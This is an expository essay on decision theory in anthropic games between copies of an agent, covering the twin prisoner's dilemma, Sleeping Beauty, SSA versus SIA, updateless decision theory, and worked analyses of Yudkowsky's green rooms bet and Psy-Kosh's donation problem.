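# Coordination and bargaining between copies of an agent in multi-player anthropic games

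## Copies, linked decisions and plans made in advance

Multi-player anthropic games are decision problems in which several agents must act without knowing which of the agents they are, or what the others have seen. "Anthropic" reasoning starts from the fact of one's own existence and position. Suppose a person wakes in one of several identical rooms and knows that a coin toss decided how many are occupied. She reasons anthropically if she uses the fact that she is awake in a room to judge how the coin fell. Philosophers usually treat such cases as puzzles about probability. They become games when the people in the rooms must make choices and the result depends on what they all do.

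In most of these games the players are copies, meaning agents with the same decision procedure and the same goals, as each would phrase them. They may be duplicates in separate rooms, or one woman on two mornings who has lost her memory in between. Copies can still want different outcomes, because the same phrasing can refer to different things. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, gives the example of two nationalists who both put "my country" first but live in different countries. Selfish copies are like this too, since each wants everything for "me".

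Copies who observe the same thing can count on deciding alike. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, compares them to two schoolchildren at opposite ends of America who divide 507 by 13. Both get 39 without communicating. Armstrong uses "linking" for any restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. If two copies receive the same offer, both accept or both refuse, so only two of the four conceivable combinations of yes and no are possible. The link is weaker when copies observe different things. A copy who sees a green wall may act differently from one who sees a red wall, although both still follow the same rule for each color.

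### A prisoner's dilemma between twins

People have long disagreed about whether an agent should make use of such a link, and the prisoner's dilemma is the simplest example. In Hofstadter's version, two players who cannot communicate each send in one word, "cooperate" or "defect", and receive money based on both answers.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $3 each | you $0, the other $5 |
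| **You defect** | you $5, the other $0 | $1 each |

Defecting pays better whatever the other player does. It pays $5 rather than $3 if the other player cooperates, and $1 rather than $0 if the other player defects. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by deviating alone. But both players would prefer the $3 each gets from mutual cooperation to the $1 each gets from mutual defection. In the twin version of the game, the other player is a copy, or "twin", who faces exactly the same choice.

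A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best expected effects and holds fixed whatever her act does not cause, including her twin's choice. If she assigns probability *p* to her twin cooperating, she expects 3*p* dollars from cooperating and 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p* dollars from defecting. Defecting has the higher expected payoff for every *p*, so she and her twin both defect and get $1 each.

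A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news, including what it indicates about the choices of others. Let *q* be the probability that the twin makes the same choice as she does. Cooperating is worth 3*q*, and defecting is worth 5(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 5 − 4*q*, so she cooperates if *q* exceeds 5/7, about 71 percent. With a perfect copy, *q* is 1, so cooperating yields $3 and defecting yields $1.

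EDT also has problems, because an act can be bad news without doing any harm. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines a gene that makes people chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum protects slightly against the abscesses. Among carriers of the gene, 89 percent of chewers die, compared with 99 percent of abstainers, and among non-carriers the figures are 8 and 11 percent. But most chewers carry the gene, so chewing is bad news, and an agent who only tries to avoid bad news will abstain and lose the protection. Some defenders of EDT reply that an evidential reasoner would chew the gum, though Yudkowsky notes that this defence is supposed to make her lose EDT's advantage in cases like the twin case.

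Hofstadter gave a different argument for cooperation in a *Scientific American* column of June 1983. He argued that if reasoning alone determines what to do, it determines the same choice for every ideal reasoner in the same position. Such a player does not need to estimate how closely the others resemble her. She asks which answer would be better for her if everybody gave it, and cooperates. Hofstadter calls players superrational if they reason this way and take into account that they belong to a group of superrational players. He thought the argument held even if the others' answers were already sealed in envelopes on the table, because the others would have followed the same reasoning as the last player.

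Hofstadter also tested the idea by writing to twenty friends and proposing a single round in which each friend's one choice would count against all nineteen others. Universal cooperation would have earned them $57 apiece and universal defection $19. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, which gave the defectors $43 each and the cooperators $15, and several of the cooperators had reasons unrelated to Hofstadter's. So a group of clever people does not behave like a group of copies. The result has little bearing on true copies, whose likeness is stipulated. Even in their case, a causal decision theorist can grant that her twin will certainly do as she does and still defect, because she cannot affect what the twin does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that both cooperation and defection still have committed defenders, despite much formal work on the arguments.

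### Sleeping Beauty

Copies also have trouble knowing what to believe. Elga (2000) set out the standard case in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her once, on Monday. On tails they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug removes her memory of the first waking. All the wakings feel the same. The problem is to determine what probability she should give heads when she wakes.

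One answer is 1/2. Beauty already knew that the coin was fair and that she would wake, so she learns nothing about the coin when she wakes. This answer is based on the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which an observer reasons as if she were drawn at random from the actual observers in a chosen reference class. Heads and tails each keep a probability of 1/2, and if the coin fell tails, Beauty is equally likely to be at either waking.

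The other answer is 1/3, which follows from the self-indication assumption (SIA). Under SIA, one reasons as if drawn at random from all possible observers, which gives more weight to worlds with more observers in one's situation. Each of the three possible wakings occurs in a world with probability 1/2, so each gets the same probability, 1/3.

| | Monday, heads | Monday, tails | Tuesday, tails |
|---|---|---|---|
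| **SSA** | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| **SIA** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Elga argues for 1/3 in two steps. If Beauty learnt that the coin had fallen tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so the two tails wakings are equally probable. If instead she learnt that it was Monday, she should give heads 1/2, because it would make no difference if the researchers tossed the coin on Monday night, after the first waking. Monday with heads is therefore as probable as Monday with tails, and each of the three wakings has probability 1/3. Answering 1/2 conflicts with the second step. On the SSA figures Monday has probability 3/4, so a Beauty who learns that it is Monday must raise heads to 2/3, even though the researchers may not have tossed the coin yet. The drawback of answering 1/3 is that Beauty's belief in heads moves from 1/2 to 1/3 overnight, although she has learnt nothing that rules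 out any possible course of events and could have predicted the change. Elga accepts this, and says that her position in time has become relevant to the coin, which it was not before the experiment.

Both rules extend to larger cases. Let *P*(*w*) be the probability of a world *w* before the experiment, *n*(*w*) the number of observers in *w* whose situation matches one's own, and *N*(*w*) the number of observers in *w* who belong to the reference class. The new probability of *w* is proportional to *P*(*w*) × *n*(*w*) under SIA and to *P*(*w*) × *n*(*w*) / *N*(*w*) under SSA.

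The reference class is the set of observers from which one imagines being randomly drawn. If it contains only Beauty's own wakings, SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2. If it also contains ten bystanders who are awake however the coin falls, the weights become 1/2 × 1/11 for heads and 1/2 × 2/12 for tails, and the probability of heads drops to about 35 percent. With more bystanders, it approaches 1/3. Armstrong finds this puzzling because the limits of the class can seem arbitrary. SIA avoids the problem, provided the class is wide enough to include every situation the observer might be in.

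Knowing the probability of tails would not be enough to determine what Beauty should do. Armstrong points out that an evidential reasoner who uses SSA generally acts just like a causal reasoner who uses SIA. The evidential reasoner keeps the probability of tails at 1/2 but counts what happens at both wakings as a result of her choice. The causal reasoner considers tails twice as likely as heads but counts only what happens at one waking. How much Beauty would pay for a bet on the coin also depends on whether she cares about her gains at the other waking.

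### Protocols and their value

One way past these disputes is to ask what the copies would have agreed on beforehand. A protocol is a rule, fixed in advance, for what each copy does on each thing it might observe; many writers call it a policy. Its value before the observation, or ex ante value, is

*V*(protocol) = Σ *P*(*w*) × *U*(*w*, protocol),

where *U* is the payoff in world *w* when every copy follows the protocol. The sum uses only the ordinary probabilities that everyone held at the start, so it takes no side between SSA and SIA. It also includes the link between the copies, since one rule governs them all. Nor does a causal decision theorist have any quarrel with it at this stage. A plan that Beauty adopts before she falls asleep really does cause what she does at both wakings, and someone about to be duplicated would gladly bind both of her successors to cooperate in the twin dilemma.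 She would have no reason to swear off gum, which is how Yudkowsky separates the gum case from those in which the evidential reasoner does better.

The value after the observation is the expected payoff that one copy computes after updating on what she sees. For a single agent who acts once, the two values lead to the same choice, because updating removes the worlds where the observation does not occur and scales up the probabilities of the rest by a common factor, which leaves the ranking of acts unchanged. *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010), a short pseudonymous explanation, describes two ways this agreement can fail. The same observation may occur more than once in the same world, as it does for Beauty, or something in the world may respond to the agent's rule before she acts on it.

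Counterfactual mugging is an example of this kind of response. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. Before the toss, the protocol "pay on heads" has an expected value of $4,950 (half of −$100 plus half of $10,000). Once the agent has seen heads, paying loses her $100 and refusing loses her nothing. AlephNeil argues that the predictor's move can count as another move by the same agent, made with the same information, which would make this apparently single-player example a game between copies.

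Two related theories make the link between copies part of the agent's reasoning. In Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, an agent treats her decision as the output of a computation that may also be running elsewhere, and chooses as though she were settling the output everywhere it runs. He presents this as a formal version of superrationality. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, went further and proposed what became updateless decision theory (UDT), in which the agent acts on the earlier calculation and so pays in counterfactual mugging even after heads. Dai describes the agent as a program *S* that receives an input *X*, containing all its memories and sense data, and returns an output *Y*. The program looks for every place where *S*, or any logically equivalent program, runs on *X*, works out what would follow from each possible *Y*, and returns the one with the best expected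 result. It never explicitly updates its probabilities. Put simply, a UDT agent follows the protocol with the highest ex ante value, whatever she has observed since. In a later version, the agent selects the whole protocol at once instead of one output for one input. Dai left open how a program should estimate the logical consequences of its own output, and assumed a "mathematical intuition" that could do it. This gap matters little in small games with exact copies, because anyone can list the protocols and add up the payoffs.

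### Agreement without communication

Copies can settle on a protocol without meeting, because each can list the same protocols, calculate the same ex ante values and find the same best one. They also do not need a shared past. In one variant of Sleeping Beauty, an incubator creates one or two people depending on a coin toss, with no earlier sleeper. Armstrong argues that a problem's origin should not change its solution if the agents, choices, probabilities and payoffs are the same, so these people should act as the copies of an earlier Beauty would.

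Copies can use the link between their decisions only if it is common knowledge that they are copies, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Copies who are unaware of it still decide alike, but they cannot use the link in their reasoning and may defect against each other like anybody else. Armstrong adds that a belief in the link can make itself true. If both agents in a prisoner's dilemma assume that they will decide alike, both cooperate and the assumption is correct. If both assume that they will decide in opposite ways, both defect and the assumption is false.

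A dilemma that Hofstadter credits to the logician Bob Wolf shows what can go wrong without common knowledge. Twenty people sit alone, each with a button. Anyone who presses gets $100. If nobody presses, each gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Hofstadter fears an avalanche, in which each player suspects that another might waver, realises that the others have the same suspicion, and ends up pressing. But if each of the other nineteen presses with an independent probability of 1 percent, holding back has an expected payoff of about $826, and pressing becomes the better choice only when that probability exceeds about 11 percent. A small doubt therefore has to grow through mutual suspicion before it justifies pressing, and common knowledge that all twenty are copies who will hold back prevents the doubt from arising.

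### Three ways in which the games differ

Games between copies vary in whether the players share their goals, whether they can tell themselves apart, and whether they can randomise.

When all the copies share one goal, each outcome has a single payoff, so "the best protocol" is well defined. Selfish copies may still agree if their positions are symmetrical, since neither can expect to gain at the other's expense while both follow the same strategy. Armstrong writes that agents who are not identical must negotiate over who gets most of the gains, and that his theory is incomplete without an agreed way to divide them. UDT does not solve this problem either. AlephNeil describes it as a method for a single player, which offers little guidance when several players have their own goals.

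The protocols copies can use depend on whether they can tell themselves apart. If their rooms are numbered, a protocol can assign one action to the copy in room 1 and another to the copy in room 2. If the rooms look the same, every copy must do the same thing, even when it would be better for only one of them to act.

Copies can use chance in place of the missing numbers. Under private randomisation, each copy chooses its act with its own independent chance device. The copies will all choose the same probability, as Armstrong observes, but their devices can give different results. This does not help in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because if both cooperate with probability *p*, each expects 1 + 3*p* − *p*² dollars, which is highest at *p* = 1. It helps a great deal in another game Hofstadter invented, in which twenty people may each send a telegram and a billion dollars goes to the sender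 if there is exactly one. If all twenty make the same choice, nobody wins. If each sends with probability 1/20, the chance of exactly one telegram is about 38 percent. Hofstadter's critics objected that a player whose die tells her not to send has no chance of winning unless she sends anyway. He replied that someone who would send anyway had never decided to abide by the die.

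## The green rooms and red rooms bet, refused before waking and accepted after

In 2009 Yudkowsky described a bet that twenty copies would want to refuse before falling asleep but would all accept after waking. The terms stay the same, and each copy learns only the colour of her room in between. Each cares as much about the others' money as about her own.

The subject agrees to go to sleep while an experimenter makes twenty copies of her. He looks up a binary digit of pi that she does not know, such as the 256th. If the digit is 1, he puts eighteen copies in green rooms and two in red rooms. If it is 0, he puts two in green rooms and eighteen in red rooms. He then asks only the copies in green rooms whether he should pay $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room. He goes ahead only if they all say yes. Everyone knows the rules from the start.

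Yudkowsky calls such a digit a logical coin. To somebody who has not worked it out, it is as uncertain as a coin toss, although only one value was ever possible. If a quantum event decided the rooms instead, a copy who believed in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics could settle the matter easily. She could hold that both results had occurred in different branches, and keep caring about the red-room copies in the other branch. She can't do this with a digit of pi, because there is no branch in which the digit is different.

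### Minus $20 before waking, plus $5.60 after

The table gives the gains and losses if every green-room copy says yes.

| | Copies in green rooms | Copies in red rooms | All twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Digit is 1** | 18 × $1 = +$18 | 2 × −$3 = −$6 | +$12 |
| **Digit is 0** | 2 × $1 = +$2 | 18 × −$3 = −$54 | −$52 |

Before the subject falls asleep, each digit has a probability of 1/2. The protocol "say yes in a green room" therefore has an ex ante value of

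1/2 × $12 + 1/2 × (−$52) = −$20.

Refusing costs nothing, so she wants her copies to refuse.

Now consider a copy who wakes and sees green walls. Eighteen of the twenty copies see green if the digit is 1, and only two do if it is 0. Green is nine times as likely in one case as in the other, so ordinary updating raises the probability of a 1 from 50 to 90 percent. She also knows that the other green-room copies will answer as she does. Her yes comes with all of theirs, and she values it at

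0.9 × $12 + 0.1 × (−$52) = $10.80 − $5.20 = +$5.60.

She accepts the bet, and so does every other copy in a green room, whatever the digit is. She would have refused only if she had thought the probability that the digit was 1 was below 13/16, or about 81 percent.

The ex ante value does not depend on how uneven the rooms are. Let there be *n* copies, with *g* of them in green rooms if the digit is 1 and *n* − *g* if it is 0, and let a green-room copy gain *a* while a red-room copy loses *b*. The two totals are *ga* − (*n* − *g*)*b* and (*n* − *g*)*a* − *gb*. Their average is

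*n*(*a* − *b*)/2,

and *g* has dropped out. Before the digit is known, any one copy is as likely to end up in a green room as in a red one, so she expects (*a* − *b*)/2, and there are *n* of her. The plan is worth adopting only if *a* is larger than *b*.

The value after the observation does depend on the split. With eighteen and two, it is 16.4*a* − 3.6*b*, which is positive until the loss reaches about 4.6 times the gain. So for a gain of $1, the copies refuse the bet before waking and accept it after whenever the loss is between $1 and about $4.56. A split of nineteen and one raises the upper limit to about $9.53. If ten copies wake in each colour whatever the digit is, seeing green walls gives no information about the digit and the conflict disappears.

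Both calculations add up money over varying numbers of people, and Yudkowsky at first suspected that he was counting the green-room copies twice, once in the probability and once in the total. He then replaced the subject with an agent that only wants there to be more paperclips. If all the green-room copies say yes, the experimenter makes one paperclip if the digit is 1 and destroys three if it is 0. If they disagree, the experimenter destroys five. Before the copying, a unanimous yes has an expected value of 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 3 = −1 paperclip. In a green room, its expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6. The two calculations still conflict, even though this version doesn't involve anyone's welfare and the number of paperclips made or destroyed no longer grows with the number of copies in green rooms.

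### What a copy should believe when she sees green

A copy calculates the bet's value as +$5.60 if it has a belief of 90 percent and counts the answers of all the green-room copies as one, as EDT does. Its belief depends on which anthropic rule it follows.

| Rule used together with EDT | Probability that the digit is 1 | Value of yes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SIA** | 9/10 | +$5.60 | accept |
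| **SSA, class of all twenty copies** | 9/10 | +$5.60 | accept |
| **SSA, class of green-room copies only** | 1/2 | −$20 | refuse |

In Sleeping Beauty, SSA and SIA disagree because the coin determines the number of wakings. Here twenty copies wake in either case, so the two rules agree as long as the reference class includes all of them. Including outsiders who are awake regardless of the digit doesn't change this, because they enlarge the class equally in both worlds.

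The answer changes if the class shrinks to the copies who see green. Such a copy reasons that somebody would wake in a green room in either world, and that she would count as that somebody in both. She therefore draws no conclusion about the digit, values the bet as the sleeper did, and refuses. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) treats EDT combined with this sort of belief, called "generalised double halving", as one of three ways to define good play for a single forgetful player. The others are the best ex ante plan, and CDT combined with a general form of the rule that gives 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty.

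A causal reasoner's answer depends on what she expects the others to do. If she uses SIA and is sure that they will all say yes, her own vote decides whether the bet goes ahead, and she values saying yes at +$5.60. If she is sure that they will refuse, her vote changes nothing. Universal acceptance and universal refusal are therefore both stable. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) cites a result of Piccione and Rubinstein that the best ex ante plan is always compatible with CDT and SIA when decisions are linked only through exact copies. In the green rooms bet, universal acceptance is also compatible with CDT and SIA, even though it loses $20 on average.

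A causal reasoner has more reason to refuse if she doubts that the others will say yes. Suppose she thinks each of them will say yes with an independent probability *p*. If the digit is 1, she needs seventeen others to say yes too, and if it is 0, she needs only one. Her yes is worth 10.8*p*¹⁷ − 5.2*p* dollars, which is positive only if *p* exceeds about 95.5 percent. Yudkowsky suggested helping causal reasoners to coordinate by fining everyone $50 if their answers conflict. The fine gives each copy a reason to match the others, but she still has to guess which answer they will give.

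### Dividing the responsibility

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on anthropic reasoning, suggested to Yudkowsky that a copy might take credit or blame for only her share of a joint decision. In the paperclip version, eighteen copies who together add one paperclip would each be responsible for 1/18 of it, and two copies who together destroy three would each be responsible for half the loss. A green-room copy then values a yes at 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1 paperclips. In the version with money she gets

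0.9 × $12/18 + 0.1 × (−$52)/2 = $0.60 − $2.60 = −$2,

and refuses.

The figure of −$2 is the ex ante value of −$20 divided by 10, which is the average of eighteen deciders and two. The same relation holds in general. Let *d*(*w*) be the number of copies who make the observation in world *w*, and so take part in the decision, and let *U*(*w*) be what the plan gains in that world compared with refusing. The expected number of deciders is *D* = Σ *P*(*w*) × *d*(*w*). A copy who uses SIA gives world *w* the probability *P*(*w*) × *d*(*w*) / *D*, and her share of the result there is *U*(*w*) / *d*(*w*). Her divided value is

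Σ [*P*(*w*) × *d*(*w*) / *D*] × [*U*(*w*) / *d*(*w*)] = (1/*D*) × Σ *P*(*w*) × *U*(*w*) = *V*/*D*,

where *V* is the ex ante value. Worlds without deciders add nothing to either sum, because the plan has no effect in them. As long as the copies' answers do not change how many of them get to decide, *D* is the same positive number for every option, and a copy ranks her options just as the sleeper did.

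In the proof, SIA multiplies by the number of deciders and sharing divides by it, so the two cancel. If a copy's beliefs were never weighted by that number, sharing distorts her calculation. Suppose the green-room gain is $4 instead of $1. The plan now gains $66 or loses $46, so its expected value beforehand is +$10. A copy who uses SSA with green-room copies as her reference class keeps the probability at 1/2, also gets +$10, and accepts. If she also divides by the number of deciders, she gets 1/2 × $66/18 − 1/2 × $46/2, or about −$9.67, and turns down a good bet.

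It is harder to explain why a copy should consider itself responsible for only a share of the payment. Under the unanimity rule, any one of the eighteen could stop the whole payment, so each seems responsible for all of it. Yudkowsky at first found the idea of dividing responsibility distasteful, though he did not rule it out.

Suppose the rules are changed so that, with *k* green rooms, each yes sets off 1/*k* of the payments. If the copies all answer alike, the totals are the same as before, but each copy now causes exactly her own share. This makes the game additive, meaning that what one decision contributes does not depend on the others. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer 2015) proves that in additive games a causal reasoner who answers 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty always maximises her ex ante payoff, and that one who answers 1/2 sometimes does not. This is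 because SIA weights each waking by the prior probability of its world, so the act with the highest expected payoff per waking also has the highest expected total, judged beforehand, over all the wakings.

Under the new rule, a causal reasoner with SIA values her yes at −$2 and refuses. An evidential reasoner with SIA still accepts. She takes her yes as a sign that every share will be paid, so she counts the full +$12 or −$52 as before. She also gives extra weight to the world with more deciders. She therefore counts the number of deciders twice, and Bostrom's proposal removes one of the two counts.

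### One copy answers for all

A lottery among the green-room copies has the same effect without any notion of responsibility. Suppose that the experimenter draws one of them at random, tells her that she is the spokesman, and lets her answer settle the matter. A copy in a green room has a 1/18 chance of hearing this if the digit is 1 and a 1/2 chance if it is 0. Her odds of nine to one become

(9 × 1/18) : (1 × 1/2) = 1 : 1.

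Her probability is back at 50 percent, so she values the bet at −$20 and refuses. A contributor to *Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, an online discussion of the game, argued that there would be no paradox if the experimenter asked somebody at random instead of requiring a unanimous answer.

SIA also gives 50 percent, because there is exactly one spokesman whatever the digit is. SSA gives 50 percent too if the reference class is all twenty copies or the spokesman alone. But if a copy used the class of green-room copies and did not narrow it when she learnt of her selection, her credence would fall to 10 percent, and she would refuse even the version with the $4 gain. This class, which gave the ex ante answer in the original game, gives a bad answer here unless she adjusts it to each new piece of information.

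It matters that the spokesman learns she was selected. Suppose instead that every green-room copy seals an answer in an envelope and the experimenter opens one at random. A causal reasoner accounts for the chance that he opens hers, and values a yes at 0.9 × 1/18 × $12 − 0.1 × 1/2 × $52 = −$2. The factors 1/18 and 1/2, previously her share of the responsibility, are now the probability that her envelope is opened. An evidential reasoner with SIA ignores this chance because she expects every envelope to contain the same answer. She still values a yes at +$5.60 and accepts.

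The result also depends on which copies the experimenter chooses from. Suppose he picks at random from all twenty, asks the question only if the chosen copy is in a green room, and otherwise cancels the bet. A copy who is asked now gives a 90 percent probability to the digit being 1, because the experimenter was nine times as likely to pick a green room in that case, and she accepts. The sleeper agrees, because the plan's expected value beforehand is 1/2 × 18/20 × $12 − 1/2 × 2/20 × $52 = +$2.80. This is positive because the experimenter usually cancels the bet when it would lose money but rarely when it would make money. In the original game he always asks the question, so seeing green walls is not evidence that the bet is more likely to take effect when the digit is 1.

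### Whether the conflict refutes a theory

Yudkowsky concluded that an agent who foresaw the conflict and could rewrite her own decision procedure would stop her later selves from updating on anthropic evidence. He took the paperclip version to suggest that this holds whatever the agent cares about. An agent who follows UDT doesn't need to make this change.

He was uneasy about giving up such updates altogether. In a universe of random fluctuations, given enough time, matter would by chance form a clump with exactly the experiences of someone reading this page. Physicists call such a clump a Boltzmann brain. People usually dismiss the idea because nearly all experiences in such a universe would be chaotic, whereas their own are orderly. But this argument relies on how common one's observations are among all observations, and so resembles a copy's update from seeing green walls to a probability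 of 90 percent. A defender of UDT could answer that the agent can choose how to act without deciding which she is, though this leaves open what she should expect to see. Her protocol applies to both the ordinary person and the Boltzmann brain, and almost all the good it can do comes through the ordinary person, because the brain lasts only a moment.

A bookmaker could turn the conflict into a certain loss. Before the subject falls asleep, he offers a side bet that costs the group $32 if the digit is 1 and pays it $33 if the digit is 0. Its expected value is +$0.50, so she takes it. Later her copies in the green rooms accept the original bet, and the group ends up with −$32 + $12 = −$20 if the digit is 1 or $33 − $52 = −$19 if it is 0. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book, and many take accepting every bet in it as a sign of irrationality.

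DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, denies that this follows. His argument concerns a similar Dutch book against Sleeping Beauty, but it also applies to the green rooms. EDT recommends the best of the acts available to an agent. If the subject can commit her copies before she falls asleep, she has not yet seen any walls, so EDT recommends committing them to refuse, and she loses nothing. If she cannot commit them, a copy who wakes in a green room has to choose then. She has good evidence that the digit is 1 and that the others will do as she does, and DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to ignore either. Before she fell asleep, the case in which the digit has the other value had equal weight, but if the digit is 1, that case does not exist.

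DiGiovanni also objects to letting payoffs decide what to believe. By that standard, the copy should assign a probability of 50 percent if she is an evidential reasoner, and a different probability if she is a causal reasoner or does not care about the other copies. He finds it bizarre that a belief about a digit of pi should depend on such things.

Here he seems to be right, because the 90 percent is accurate. If the experimenter repeated the game with many digits, nine in ten of the copies who woke in green rooms would be in a game where the digit was 1. They could also profit by betting separately. Suppose each green-room copy may make her own bet, which wins her $1 if the digit is 1 and loses her $3 if it is 0. At 90 percent she expects to gain $0.60. The sleeper, adding up these bets, expects 1/2 × $18 − 1/2 × $6 = +$6, which is $0.60 each for an average of ten deciders. In the joint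 bet, the same belief leads to a loss only when the copy combines it with the joint payoff of everybody's answer.

One of Conitzer's games shows that payoffs are a poor test of beliefs. Beauty wakes three times, with no coin toss, and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. If she is a causal reasoner who assumes that her other two choices match each other, pressing Right gains her $100 whichever button they were. So she presses it every time and ends up with $100 instead of $200. Her beliefs are not in dispute, since each day has a probability of 1/3. Conitzer then adds a biased coin. Beauty plays this same game 99 percent of the time, and otherwise she is paid for pressing Left. A Beauty who got the coin's odds backwards would press Left and earn more than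 one who got them right.

In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz likewise argues that a Dutch book does not show that Beauty is irrational, at least if she answers 1/2.

Refusing to update also has problems. DiGiovanni notes that the proof of ex ante optimality for EDT with the narrowest reference class assumes that agents act alike exactly when they have the same information, and that each values all the agents' payoffs equally. Without these assumptions, ex ante optimality is not guaranteed. Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015) constructs bets that make evidential decision theorists lose money whether they answer 1/2 or 1/3. His argument assumes that an agent's choice is evidence about what she does in situations where her information is different but symmetrical.

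This can happen in a game with two coins. If both land heads, the experimenter wakes a Beauty in each of rooms 1, 2 and 3. After any other result, he wakes only one Beauty, in a different room for each of the three results. A sign in each occupied room truthfully tells the Beauty one room she is not in, chosen at random from the other two. The Beauties pick coupon A or coupon B for a charity they all support, and the coupon counts only if they all pick the same one. Coupon A pays $12 after two heads and nothing otherwise. Coupon B pays $6 after two heads and $2.40 otherwise. Before anyone wakes, the expected payout is $3 for A and $3.30 for B.

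A Beauty now reads "not room 2". The other signs are no better or worse than hers, so she expects any other Beauties to choose as she does. If she uses the narrowest reference class, she considers only how likely it was that somebody would read this sign. The chance is 3/4 after two heads, when two Beauties might read it, and 1/3 on average after the other results. The probability of two heads therefore rises from 1/4 to 3/7. Coupon A then seems to be worth about $5.14 and coupon B about $3.94, so she wrongly picks A. SIA raises the probability to 1/2, and she again picks A. If she uses SSA with the class of all the Beauties who wake, the probability stays at 1/4 and she picks B. This reverses the green rooms result, where the narrow class gave the sleeper's answer and the wide class did not.

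DiGiovanni adds a case in which the agents have the same information but may not act alike. Ten people enter a room, and a coin toss decides whether one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket or all ten do. Anyone in a red jacket may take a deal that pays her, say, $2 if there is one jacket and costs her $1 if there are ten. Suppose she does not update on having a jacket, and counts only her own money because she is unsure what the others will do or does not care about them. She values the deal at 1/2 × $2 − 1/2 × $1 = +$0.50 and takes it. Before the coin toss, she would have valued a plan to take the deal if given a jacket at 1/2 × 1/10 × $2 − 1/2 × $1 = −$0.40. If she had updated, she would have put the chance of a single jacket at 1/11 and refused.

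Dynamic inconsistency is therefore weak evidence against SIA, and every rule of belief in these examples is dynamically inconsistent under at least one decision theory. It is stronger evidence against using EDT with SIA to guide copies who share a goal. If the experimenter ran the game a hundred times with different digits, groups who followed that combination would lose about $2,000, while groups who refused the bet would lose nothing. DiGiovanni can accept this figure and still deny that any single copy made a mistake.

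DiGiovanni's defence relies on the difference between copies who could have committed themselves in advance and copies who could not. Armstrong rejects that difference because he treats a problem's origin as irrelevant. If an incubator creates the twenty copies, there is no earlier sleeper who could have committed them to refusing the bet. By Armstrong's reasoning they should still refuse, while by DiGiovanni's they should accept.

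In a comment on DiGiovanni's essay, a reader pointed out another reason commitment is often impractical. An agent may foresee that her later self will act against her present wishes, but still want to leave the details of a plan to that later self, who will be better placed to work them out. She would do better to turn herself into an updateless agent, and the reader expects most agents to descend from ones who did. That gives the sleeper a reason to become updateless before the experimenter makes the copies. But a copy who comes out of an incubator into a green room has already seen the walls, and by her own calculation becoming updateless now would cost her $5.60.

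## Ten people deciding a donation, the same conflict without copies

The conflict in the green rooms bet does not depend on copying, although the bet begins with an experimenter making copies of somebody. Psy-Kosh, a pseudonymous commenter on Yudkowsky's post, showed this with a version that uses twenty ordinary people, who can first discuss strategy for as long as they like. They then draw marbles from one of two buckets, one with eighteen green and two red, the other with two green and eighteen red. An unknown digit of pi determines which bucket they use. Each person keeps the marble she draws and looks at it in private. Those with green marbles then get the same question as the copies in green rooms, on the same terms.

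The arithmetic is the same as in the version with copies. A plan to say yes has an expected value of −$20 before the draw, but +$5.60 for someone who has drawn green and therefore thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the bucket is the mostly green one.

The 90 percent is harder to dispute here than in the green rooms, where a copy could use SSA with a narrow reference class and stay at 50 percent. A woman holding a green marble existed before the draw and could have drawn red. Eighteen of the twenty marbles in one bucket were green, against two in the other, so she can reach 90 percent without SSA or SIA. If the conflict is a reason to stop updating on anthropic evidence, it is also a reason to stop updating on ordinary evidence such as the color of a marble.

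### The donation game

*Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous cousin_it, restates the puzzle in simpler terms. Ten people who care about saving children in Africa go into separate rooms, and an experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he makes one of them, chosen at random, a "decider", and if it lands tails, he makes nine of them deciders. He tells each person whether she is a decider, but nothing about the others. Each decider then says "yea" or "nay", and the experimenter donates to a charity according to their answers.

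| | Heads, one decider | Tails, nine deciders |
|---|---|---|
| **All deciders say yea** | $100 | $1,000 |
| **All deciders say nay** | $700 | $700 |
| **The deciders disagree** | cannot happen | $0 |

Suppose the ten meet beforehand. If they all pledge to say yea, the expected donation is 1/2 × $100 + 1/2 × $1,000 = $550. If they all pledge to say nay, the charity gets $700 for certain. Since they have names, they could also agree that some will say yea and the rest nay, but because of the disagreement rule, the best such plan, with one person assigned to yea and nine to nay, brings in only $355 on average. So they pledge to say nay.

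Now one of them sits in her room and hears that she is a decider. This had a 9/10 chance of happening on tails and a 1/10 chance on heads, so she raises the probability of tails to 90 percent. If the other deciders answer as she does, yea is worth

0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910,

and nay is still worth $700. Yea becomes the better answer once the probability of tails passes 2/3, and she is well past that. The same conflict would arise for any sure donation between $550 and $910.

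The post asks which answer is right and why. It does not accept "UDT requires nay" as an answer unless the respondent also identifies the error in the argument for yea.

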